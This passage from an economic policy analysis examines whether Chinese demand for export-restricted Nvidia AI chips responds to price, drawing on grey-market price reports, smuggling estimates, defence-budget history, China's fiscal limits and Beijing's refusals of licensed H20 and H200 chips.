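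Other companies have less room to increase spending. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). It had sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI, and it does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028. NextFin News reported that Tencent's free cash flow turned negative for the first time in the second quarter, at −13.8 billion yuan. That figure overstates the strain on its finances, because Tencent had paid 51.4 billion yuan in advance for computing power.

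Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, told The New York Times that financing would probably constrain Chinese AI more than the chip controls in the long run. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder has said the company can't afford to train the largest models. If chip prices rose, a laboratory in that position would have to buy fewer chips unless it got more money.

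The largest companies do not face an immediate budget ceiling. Crowdfund Insider reports that Moody's thinks their cash reserves could absorb 12 to 24 months of heavy spending without much harm to their credit. Tencent expects its capital spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company might lower its long-term computing targets, but the reason given was changing government rules on computing power, so the remark is weak evidence that the company responds to price.

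### Rising aircraft costs and shrinking fleets

Combat aircraft have been getting more expensive for a century, which makes them the best long-run example of how rising prices affect a military budget. In 1979 Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, plotted the cost of American tactical aircraft against time. The series began with a Wright brothers' aircraft from 1910, and he later extended it to the F-18 of the early 1980s. Unit cost had risen about fourfold every decade, according to *Augustine's Law* (Johnstone, 2022). Augustine then projected both the cost trend and the growth of the defence budget. The lines crossed in 2054, when the whole budget would buy a single aircraft. By about 2150, one aircraft would cost more than the country's annual output.

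When aircraft prices rise faster than the budget for aircraft, the budget buys fewer of them each year. A fourfold price rise each decade is about 15% a year. If the budget grows by 5% a year, purchases shrink by almost 9% a year and halve in less than eight years.

Later work has revised Augustine's trend but still finds rising costs. Augustine did not adjust for inflation, which accounts for part of the rise. *Augustine, costs and defense industries* (Hartley, 2022) reports that fighter prices have not kept quadrupling every decade. The latest generation of jets costs almost ten times as much as the first, and much of the increase tracks weight and generation. *Rising Costs* (Hartley, 2020) found costs climbing at different rates for almost every type of British military aircraft. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* puts the average cost of an F-35 in 2016 at $140 million. Frank Kendall,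 then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that a crewed Next Generation Air Dominance fighter, a later design, would cost $300 million.

Fighter fleets have shrunk as costs have grown. The Royal Air Force had about 1,000 Hunter fighters in 1955 and 160 Typhoons in 2021. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985, although the drop looks larger because 1985 fell in the middle of the Reagan administration's military build-up. Hartley argues that hard budget limits produce a downward-sloping demand curve, because armed forces with no more money to spend buy less when the price rises.

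Hartley's data on British fighters provide a check on this. If the budget is fixed, price multiplied by the number built should stay roughly constant from one aircraft type to the next.

| Fighter | Date of contract | Unit price | Number built | Price × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitfire | 1940 | £9,700 | 20,351 | £197 million |
| Meteor | 1946 | £47,137 | 3,947 | £186 million |
| Hunter | 1955 | £55,626 | 1,972 | £110 million |
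| Lightning | 1959 | £160,000 | 337 | £54 million |

*Prices are adjusted for inflation, cover the airframe only and come from one contract for each aircraft. The numbers built include exports.*

The Spitfire and the Meteor fit a fixed budget surprisingly well, though this may be a coincidence, since the war ended between the two contracts. The later aircraft don't fit. The Hunter cost only 18% more than the Meteor, yet manufacturers built half as many. Something besides price must have reduced the order, such as a smaller budget or less need for fighters. Hartley attributes the decline after 1945 to rising unit costs, but that claim seems too strong for the drop from the Meteor to the Hunter.

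Improvements in aircraft performance also complicate the comparison. A modern fighter could easily defeat one from the 1950s, so an air force can cut its fleet without becoming weaker. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* separates cost increases that the armed forces could not control, such as wages and materials, from those they chose, such as stealth. A service that chooses a more expensive aircraft gets a more capable one, whereas a buyer who pays five times the normal price for a smuggled server gets the same server.

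CSIS cites a 2009 Pentagon study which found that integrated circuits had improved enormously with practically no growth in cost. A fixed budget therefore buys more computing power with each generation of chips, whereas it buys fewer fighters with each generation of aircraft. A state facing a steep markup on today's chips might recover some of the lost compute later without spending more.

### How far a government can raise its ceiling

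Budget ceilings can rise steeply in wartime. American defence spending rose from less than 2% of national output in 1940 to more than a third in 1945. The federal government paid for this with higher taxes and heavy borrowing, and it stopped production of civilian cars.

The Manhattan Project is a natural comparison for a race to build decisive AI. It cost about $2 billion, several times what its planners had itemised in late 1942, and the government kept paying. But in its most expensive year it took only around 0.4% of American output and 1% of federal spending. The government could absorb a huge overrun because the project was small beside the rest of the war effort. The project stayed below the kink in the demand curve, so it is not evidence of what a government does when a programme threatens to consume its budget. Part of the overrun also paid for a larger project that pursued several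 routes to a bomb at once.

A million B300s at US prices would cost about 0.3% of China's annual output, close to the Manhattan Project's share of US output at its peak in 1944. At $3 million a server, they would cost about 1.8%, more than four times the Manhattan Project's share. China has the resources to do this, but the comparison overstates the case for inelasticity, because the United States in 1944 was fighting a world war and had already accepted rationing, high taxes and a vast deficit.

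The Soviet Union kept a very high ceiling on military spending for decades in peacetime. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%, because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more in roubles than it had assumed, not because it had discovered twice as many of them. Soviet leaders had evidently been willing to pay these costs, which supports the idea that a state in a serious rivalry will tolerate expensive weapons. By the 1980s the CIA put the burden at around 15% or more, compared with about 6% in the United States.

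Even so, the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had almost stopped growing for several years after the mid-1970s. A budget limit may have been one reason, since the economy was slowing, but analysts also blamed production bottlenecks and problems with new technology. The Soviet case suggests that the ceiling on military spending was high, but it doesn't show how firmly the ceiling held when costs rose.

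Iran's experience under sanctions points to a harder limit. Dizaji and Farzanegan (2021), in *Do Sanctions Constrain Military Spending of Iran?*, used annual data from 1960 to 2017 and controlled for oil income, war and the military spending of other countries in the region. They estimated that sanctions imposed by several countries together reduced Iran's military spending by about 77% in the long run. Sanctions by the United States alone had no statistically significant effect.

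Iran faced serious threats throughout this period, so the result is a reason not to assume that threatened states can always find the money. But 58 annual observations are few for such a large estimate, and official figures can miss money that reaches armed groups through other channels. Sanctions also cut Iran's income from oil and trade, whereas chip controls mainly raise the price of one import. The study is therefore better evidence about income elasticity than about price elasticity. China is much less likely than Iran to run short of dollars, since it holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves.

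China's budget has tightened. The official deficit for 2026 is 5.89 trillion yuan, around 4% of GDP, and it excludes large bond issues that finance other public accounts. The International Monetary Fund's wider measure, which includes borrowing by local government companies, put the 2025 deficit at 14.3% of GDP, according to BOFIT (2026). Interest payments make up almost a fifth of central government spending, and MERICS (2026) doubts that Beijing can sustain further large spending increases.

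Chinese law also caps central government debt, which stood at 41.2 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. The limit for 2026 is 48.6 trillion, and the borrowing already planned leaves room for a little under $100 billion more. That would be enough for Beijing to buy a million B300s at US prices, but not at $3 million a server. The limit is not very strict, though, because China's legislature can change it during the year. In October 2023 it approved an extra 1 trillion yuan of government bonds, mainly for disaster relief and flood defences.

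### What gives way first

Other purchases in the same budget are the easiest to cut, because a ministry can often delay them without asking for new money. Equipment took about 41% of China's defence budget in 2017, according to the government's 2019 defence white paper. If the share is the same now, a million B300s at US prices would take about 60% of a year's equipment spending. The armed forces would have to give up many ships, aircraft and missiles, and the managers of those programmes would object. Hartley describes similar choices for Britain and other European states, which may have to import equipment, share programmes with allies, raise the defence budget or abandon a whole capability, as New Zealand did with combat aircraft.

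The AI companies could pay part of the bill, and local governments already help them with cheap land and energy. Sharing the cost raises the ceiling without changing the defence budget. But the buyer with the security motive then no longer pays the whole bill, so a company's shareholders or a city's finances may set the limit.

At $3 million a server, a million chips would cost more than China's entire defence budget. Beijing would need to cut civilian spending, borrow or both. Its stated rule is to protect key spending and cut general spending. In line with that rule, the 2026 plan raises the science and technology budget by 10% and defence by 7%, while total central spending rises by 5.5%. The seven items listed by the Finance Ministry, including defence, science, education, policing and interest, already take up about 85% of the central government's own spending. Cutting everything else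 would free roughly $100 billion, enough to buy just over a quarter of the chips.

Transfers to local governments are a much larger target for cuts, and the $375 billion bill equals about a quarter of them. But these transfers help pay for schools, pensions and salaries, and China's Ministry of Finance acknowledges that some local governments are already in financial difficulty. Social security is the largest category in the combined central and local budget, and Beijing has increased it by 51% since 2019. Large cuts to social security would quickly hurt many people.

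Borrowing is therefore the most likely source of money for a sudden, very large purchase, because it spreads the cost over many years and no ministry has to lose funding immediately. It suits a single emergency better than a continuing race, in which the state would need to borrow again for each generation of chips while still paying interest on the previous loan. Budget priorities can also shift, but more slowly. Chinese defence spending rose by almost half between 2019 and 2025, more than twice as fast as general public spending. At its current growth of 7% a year, the defence budget would take about 24 years to grow fivefold, while the price of a restricted chip can rise that much in far less time. A single programme can grow faster than the whole defence budget, but only by taking money from other programmes.

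## Prices and quantities of restricted Nvidia chips in China

The $3 million price for a B300 server in China is recent. At the end of 2025, the same eight-chip server cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $590,000) in China and about $500,000 in the US. The price wedge, the gap between what a chip costs in an open market and what a restricted buyer pays, was less than 20%. By late November 2026, the Chinese price was five to six times the US price.

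Even with a price rise that large, it is hard to estimate how much less Chinese buyers purchase when chips become more expensive. Most reported prices are sellers' quotes, estimates of how many chips reached China vary widely, and Chinese demand for AI was growing fast over the same months.

### The price of a B300 server

Buyers in China get B300s through the grey market, the trade in export-restricted chips outside authorised channels. Reuters journalists Pan, Mo and Chen, citing four anonymous industry sources, reported in April 2026 that the price of a B300 server had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million. In June the Financial Times put the price above 8 million yuan after interviewing chip traders, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

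The Washington Post reported the highest prices after visiting an electronics market in Shenzhen in November. A server there cost $3 million to $3.4 million, up from $2 million two months earlier, according to the account of the Post's report in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million about two weeks before the Post's report.

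| Date | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | 1.2 | Reuters |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | 1.9 | Reuters |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0 | Financial Times |
| September 2026 | $2 million | 3.6 | Washington Post |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November 2026 | $3.0–3.4 million | 5.5–6.2 | Washington Post |

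*The multiples use a US price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 for 2026.*

The US price is uncertain too. The Financial Times used $400,000, which would raise the June multiple from 2.0 to about 2.8. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the Post a range of $500,000 to $600,000.

None of the prices in the table comes from a documented sale. Reuters and the Financial Times relied on people in the trade, and the South China Morning Post relied on vendors' asking prices. The Post gave the September figure in November, as a comparison. By early December, Shenzhen resellers were telling the Post that B300 servers had sold out, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. Buyers who wanted hardware immediately had to take older chips. A $3 million quote from a seller with no stock doesn't show that anyone would pay that much.

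Rents give a rough idea of whether a commercial buyer would pay $3 million for a B300 server. In April one rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month in China, according to Pan and colleagues. At that rent, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would recover the price in about three years, before electricity costs. Recovering $3 million would take almost nine years, by which time the server would probably be obsolete. A company planning to rent out the server would therefore have little reason to pay that much unless rents had also risen steeply since April.

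A smuggled server is worth less than an official one because Nvidia won't repair or support it. If anyone does pay five times the US price for one, they must value the chips very highly or need them very soon.

Large markups are also new. In 2024, renting high-end Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. In July 2025, a server with eight B200s, the Blackwell chip that preceded the B300, cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the US price, according to Wu and Olcott (2025) in the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The price had fallen from more than 4 million yuan in May. So for most of the time that controls on advanced chips have existed, grey-market prices gave little reason to think that Chinese buyers would pay almost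 anything.

### Older Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascends

Prices of much weaker chips rose as well. Servers with A100s, a five-year-old Nvidia chip, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip that start-ups use to run language models, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. These figures also come from traders, and the higher price for each product is the top of a range.

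The prices of both chips rose by a larger percentage than the B300's over those months. This is expected if buyers who couldn't get or afford a B300 bought older chips instead. An A100 is poorly suited to training a frontier model, but it can still run smaller models for customers. Many buyers evidently had a substitute for the B300, even if a state that wanted to train the most capable models did not.

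In September, sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a Huawei Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), which summarises a report in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. It attributes the rise to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers buy on the grey market at several times the normal price. Demand probably contributed too, since some of China's biggest technology companies were already scrambling for Huawei chips in April, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*.

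IFP's comparison of the B30A with Huawei's 910C implied that buyers would stay with Nvidia until its chips cost nearly three times as much. The B300 is a different chip, but its markup had passed that level by September. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips. Price, fear of losing access to Nvidia and pressure from Beijing could each push them in that direction.

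### How many chips reach China

Estimating elasticity also requires quantities, which are much harder to find than prices. CNAS estimated that smugglers diverted about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The central figure is about a seventh of the one million Nvidia processors that Epoch AI estimates reached China legally that year.

Wu and Olcott had better evidence for a shorter period. They reviewed dozens of sales contracts and company filings, and spoke to people who knew about the deals. They estimated that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months of 2025. If buyers had spent all of that on B200 servers at the July price, they would have got about 16,000 chips.

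The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server, networking and cooling, uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

The second figure, at least $11 billion in 2026, comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The trade category also includes servers that the United States doesn't restrict.

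Nanos and colleagues think AI servers account for much of the gap because the average unit in the flows they examined was worth $350,000 to $450,000. That reasoning is fairly strong. If ordinary servers cost $15,000 each and AI servers $550,000, an average of $400,000 would mean that 28% of the units were ordinary servers, but these would make up only about 1% of the value. The accuracy of the customs values is less certain, and so is the claim that $11 billion is a minimum.

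| Estimate | Period | Published figure | Rough number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 140,000 |
| Wu and Olcott | Three months of 2025 | More than $1 billion | 16,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade data | 2026 | At least $11 billion | 80,000–160,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Cumulative | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000–1.1 million |

*The trade-data range assumes that importers paid between one and two times the US price of $550,000 a server.*

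The annual figures are hard to reconcile with the cumulative one, since three years at 140,000 to 160,000 chips a year would total fewer than half a million. Either CNAS's central estimate is much too low, the trade statistics miss a large part of the flow, or SemiAnalysis's total is too high. The chips also differ in computing power, and a B300 has far more than the Hopper chips that were current in 2024.

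The average customs value is also far below the prices quoted in Shenzhen. Middlemen add their margin after the border, which could explain some of the difference, and most of the 2026 shipments must have arrived before the price reached $3 million. Large buyers may also pay much less per server than people buying at market stalls. In that case, the prices reported in headlines apply to only a small part of the trade.

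### What the price rise implies about elasticity

A fall in the supply of smuggled chips would reveal the elasticity of demand only if demand had not also changed. Economists call the difficulty of separating the effects of changes in supply from those of changes in demand the identification problem.

In China, supply fell in 2026 while demand grew. Traders told the Financial Times that supplies had dwindled as American investigations intensified, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that use of their models, measured in tokens, had grown as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March, according to a Morgan Stanley figure cited by Pan and colleagues. The need for chips probably grew less, because better software gets more tokens out of each chip, but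 it must have grown substantially.

It is still possible to calculate what the elasticity would be under stated assumptions. Let D be the factor by which demand would have grown if prices had not changed, Q the factor by which the quantity bought actually changed, and P the factor by which the price rose. If elasticity is constant, then:

elasticity = ln(D ÷ Q) ÷ ln P

The price of a B300 server in China rose about fivefold between late 2025 and late November 2026, so P is 5. The table gives the elasticity for different values of D and Q.

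| Quantity bought | No growth in demand | Demand doubles | Demand quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Falls by half | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| Falls by 80% | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.86 |

Ignoring growth in demand always makes it look less elastic than it is. An observer who saw purchases hold steady while the price rose fivefold might conclude that demand was perfectly inelastic. But if demand had quadrupled in the meantime, so that buyers would have wanted four times as many chips at the old price, the true elasticity would be 0.86.

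If demand at unchanged prices grew by a factor of two to four and the quantity ended between half its late-2025 level and that full level, the elasticity is between 0.43 and 1.29. If quotes overstate the prices people pay, and those prices rose only threefold, the range is 0.63 to 1.89. Under these assumptions, the data rule out perfectly inelastic demand but don't show whether demand is inelastic or elastic.

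The elasticity estimate also depends on the dates chosen. The price only doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. If demand also doubled in those months and the quantity stayed the same, the elasticity was 1. The much steeper price rise in the autumn implies a lower elasticity only if demand didn't accelerate too.

The A100 is a slightly simpler case, because China already has a large stock and a crackdown on smuggling doesn't remove chips already there. If that stock stayed constant while the price tripled, demand for A100s was inelastic only if buyers would have wanted less than three times that stock at the old price. Some of the extra demand came from people who had given up on newer chips, so the quantity wanted at the old price could have tripled.

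A drop in grey-market sales in July 2025 is better evidence that buyers have alternatives. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a much weaker chip. Several distributors told Wu and Olcott that sales of B200s and other restricted chips then fell noticeably. Many buyers were apparently willing to accept a weaker Nvidia chip rather than buy the best one whatever the price. There are no figures for the size of the drop, and some buyers may only have paused while they compared prices.

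### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The American rule on remote access shows how cutting supply in one market can raise demand in another. BIS announced the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). It restricts data centres that rent to Chinese companies and requires a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US technology companies may qualify for exceptions.

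The rule was a supply shock for Chinese companies as a group, because they lost access to some of the compute they had been renting abroad. It also increased demand for chips inside China, because a company that could no longer rent a B300 overseas had to buy a server, rent one inside China or do without.

Afterwards, the rent for a B300 in China rose almost 10% between mid-November and early December, according to 方. In the United States it fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Three people told CNBC that sellers were offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s, and two of the three said the chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Stan adds that data centres in Asia were trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers and that rents there had dipped. The rule had cut some Chinese customers off from chips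 that were now being offered to others.

The purchase price of a B300 server rose mostly for other reasons. A week before the announcement it had already reached $2.8 million, so the rule can account for at most the last 8 to 21% of the increase since late 2025. The rule's share may be smaller still, because the supply of compute abroad was shrinking before BIS acted. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for customers from outside China.

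The elasticity of Chinese companies' demand can't be calculated from the 10% rise in rents alone, because it is unknown how much compute the rule removed. Assuming nothing else changed, the elasticity would be about 0.5 if the rule removed 5% of the compute available to these companies, and about 2.3 if it removed 20%. Under the same assumption, demand would be inelastic only if the loss was less than about 9%. Some overseas contracts may also have continued after the rule took effect, so rents in the first two weeks may not reflect its full effect.

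### Who pays these prices

Most of the buyers that journalists have identified are companies. Large Chinese AI developers with international businesses avoid ordering restricted chips themselves because doing so would break US rules. Wu and Olcott found that independent data-centre operators, which sell computing services to others, had become important customers in 2025. Smaller firms in technology, finance and health care also bought chips, as did companies on the US entity list, which bars American suppliers from selling to them without a licence. These buyers' projects were much smaller than the clusters that leading technology companies build.

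A large developer can therefore be the final user of a smuggled chip without owning it. Pan and colleagues report that strong demand from Chinese technology companies was pushing up B300 prices, even though many of these companies kept Nvidia hardware off their books for fear of American sanctions. They also found that some companies could no longer afford to buy at 7 million yuan and were looking at rentals instead. These companies were responding to price at a level well below $3 million.

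Some of the demand in China comes from foreign buyers. According to Shalev, a Shenzhen vendor told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years. Their purchases raise the local price but don't reflect Beijing's willingness to pay.

Evidence about state buyers comes mainly from procurement records. Buying restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China if import duties have been paid, which may explain why public institutions mention them in open tenders. A Reuters review found that dozens of Chinese entities, including government and military organisations, had bought small numbers of A100s, H100s and other restricted chips in about a year, according to Capital Brief's *China bought Nvidia chips despite US ban*. A later Reuters review of hundreds of tenders, summarised by investingLive, identified ten buyers of servers with restricted chips, including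 universities and research institutes.

Both reviews date from 2024 or earlier, before prices rose, so they show that state-linked bodies wanted these chips but not what they would pay now. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026) mentions more recent reports that procurement records of Chinese state institutions list orders for restricted products. An order in a tender doesn't prove delivery, and secret military purchases would not appear in public records. The state could also be paying indirectly, through contractors.

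When few chips are available, they go to the buyers who value them most, and the price reflects how much those few buyers value them. A high price therefore does not prove that demand is inelastic. Suppose Chinese buyers would take 10,000 servers at $700,000 each but only 100 at $3 million. If smugglers can supply only 100, the price rises to $3 million, even though that increase eliminates 99% of demand and the elasticity between the two prices is about 3.2.

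A military research institute that needs one server might well be among the 100. It would pay $3 million instead of $550,000, and many institutes could afford the extra $2.45 million. The same premium on a 100,000-chip cluster, about the size CSIS estimates for the largest American training runs, would be more than $30 billion. A few expensive purchases are not evidence that Beijing would pay the premium on a cluster of that size.

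## When Beijing turned down chips it could buy

In 2025 and 2026, as smugglers' prices for Nvidia's best chips rose, the Chinese government repeatedly stopped companies from buying weaker Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let them have. These decisions are better evidence about strategic demand than grey-market prices, because the state itself made them. They count against the argument that this demand is price-inelastic, since a state that wanted compute at almost any price would not block purchases at ordinary prices.

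### The H20 and the rules for state data centres

Washington halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials pressed large technology companies to justify their orders. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April to about $50 million in the quarter to October.

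In September the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits.

State-owned buyers faced tighter rules. According to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to get more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. In November 2025, Reuters reported stricter national guidance under which new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips.

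A rule that half the chips must be Chinese can make demand for Nvidia chips unresponsive to price. If a data centre can get only 5,000 Ascends, it can install fewer than 5,000 Nvidia chips, however cheap they are. The rules are also strictest for the buyers closest to the state, and these buyers' demand is supposed to be the least sensitive to price.

### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw speed. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it, according to Jordamøn. Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for operations abroad, but the American licences required the chips to stay in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, and the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the same in May.

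Beijing partly relented in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that the companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The total under discussion was fewer than 200,000 chips, which Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, puts at less than half of what Chinese companies had requested.

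Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in mid-July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, although Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, and it allowed them to ship chips to Hong Kong.

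Hong Kong has its own customs border, but American export rules treat it as part of China, so chips stored there satisfied both governments. They were not much use there because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two anonymous sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October but had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast at the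 start of December 2026 therefore included no licensed Hopper sales to China.

| H200 chips | Number |
|---|---|
| American cap on sales to China | 850,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Requested by Chinese companies by July | more than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | under 200,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October | about 89,000 |
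| Received by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

*The figure implied by Nvidia's sales assumes $27,000 a chip.*

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

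Washington doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to H200 sales before November. Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

An H200 has roughly 40% of a B300's computing power, so if the estimate is right, the 600,000 H200s Beijing was holding back amount to about 240,000 B300-equivalents. The highest forecast that IFP collected for Huawei's entire 2026 output was 160,000.

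### What the refusal implies about demand

Beijing must have refused the chips for some reason other than price, such as avoiding dependence on an American supplier or protecting Huawei's business. The companies were willing to pay, and $16 billion is only about 6% of China's announced defence budget.

A state should buy a chip only if the chip is worth more to it than the price plus the harm from increased dependence. Someone who thinks Beijing would pay five times the normal price for an H200 is assuming the chip is worth about $150,000 to Beijing. At a price of $27,000, refusing it makes sense only if the harm exceeds $123,000 per chip, or $74 billion for 600,000 chips. That is more than the central government's whole science and technology budget. It is more natural to conclude that an H200 is worth well under $150,000 to Beijing, though Beijing could conceivably value independence at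 more than $74 billion.

The refusal is still compatible with inelastic demand in the textbook sense. If companies want 400,000 chips and Beijing admits 100,000, a 25% price rise probably won't change imports, because companies would still want more than the quota. An economist who looked only at prices and imports would measure an elasticity of zero. The cause would be a political limit on purchases, which is almost the opposite of the state wanting all the compute it can get.

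The usual argument also assumes that security aims add to commercial demand. Here companies wanted more Nvidia chips and the state restricted their purchases. Those restrictions probably also caused some of the markup on H200s inside China. In October a university procurement notice listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each (about $65,000), according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. That is more than twice the reported price of a licensed H200, though two chips are a tiny sample.

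### Why Beijing refused

The simplest explanation is that Beijing wants an independent chip industry and accepts less compute now to get one. The Straits Times reports that officials worry a flood of American processors would hold back Chinese chipmakers. The July decision fits this explanation well, because companies had to show that Chinese chips couldn't meet their needs, and Beijing admitted small batches while keeping most of the hardware off the mainland. Analysts told Feng that the aim was probably to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up.

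One problem with this explanation is that Huawei already can't make enough Ascends to meet demand, so blocking an H200 doesn't give it another sale this year. Protection can still help by persuading developers to write software for Ascend and by assuring chipmakers that new factories will have customers. These benefits take years, so Beijing must be willing to wait for them.

Beijing may instead have been bargaining for better chips. This fits the events of 2025, when Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and Washington then offered the much stronger H200. Bargaining explains Beijing's later decision to block the H200 less well. If Beijing was holding out for Blackwell, it gave way in July, when it began admitting some H200s even though Washington still barred Blackwell sales. It may have kept the quantities small to keep up the pressure, or it may have wanted something else in the wider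 trade talks.

A third possibility is that officials feared hidden controls in the hardware, such as a way to track the chips or switch them off remotely. They had some reason to worry. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposed putting tracking technology into exported chips, according to Jordamøn. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches.

Officials seem to have considered the danger manageable, because their July decision let some of China's most important AI companies train models on the chips. Limiting each company to about 10,000 chips would reduce the damage from a remote shutdown, but storing the rest in Hong Kong would not, since a kill switch would work there too. The fear was probably real for military and government networks, but it doesn't explain why Beijing stopped commercial developers from buying more than about 10,000 chips each.

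Or Beijing may not regard frontier AI as decisive, in which case the extra compute wasn't worth the harm to Huawei. The July decision counts against the strongest version of this view, because a government indifferent to frontier models would have had little reason to ease a training bottleneck. But the way Beijing distributed the chips supports a weaker version. Several companies each received about 10,000 H200s, which have roughly the computing power of the 25,000 older chips that trained GPT-4, a model OpenAI finished in 2022. A government determined to match the American leaders could have given one laboratory 100,000 chips, as CSIS's threshold argument would predict.

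A desire for independence therefore explains more of the record than the other motives do, but it does not fully replace the last of them. If Beijing had expected the most powerful model to decide the rivalry within a few years, it would have seen independence as a poor reason to leave 600,000 chips in storage.

### What Chinese plans and leaders say about AI

Chinese leaders have called AI strategic for years. The government's 2017 AI plan described the technology as a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. These statements show that Beijing considers AI important, but they don't say that the first country to build the most powerful model will win.

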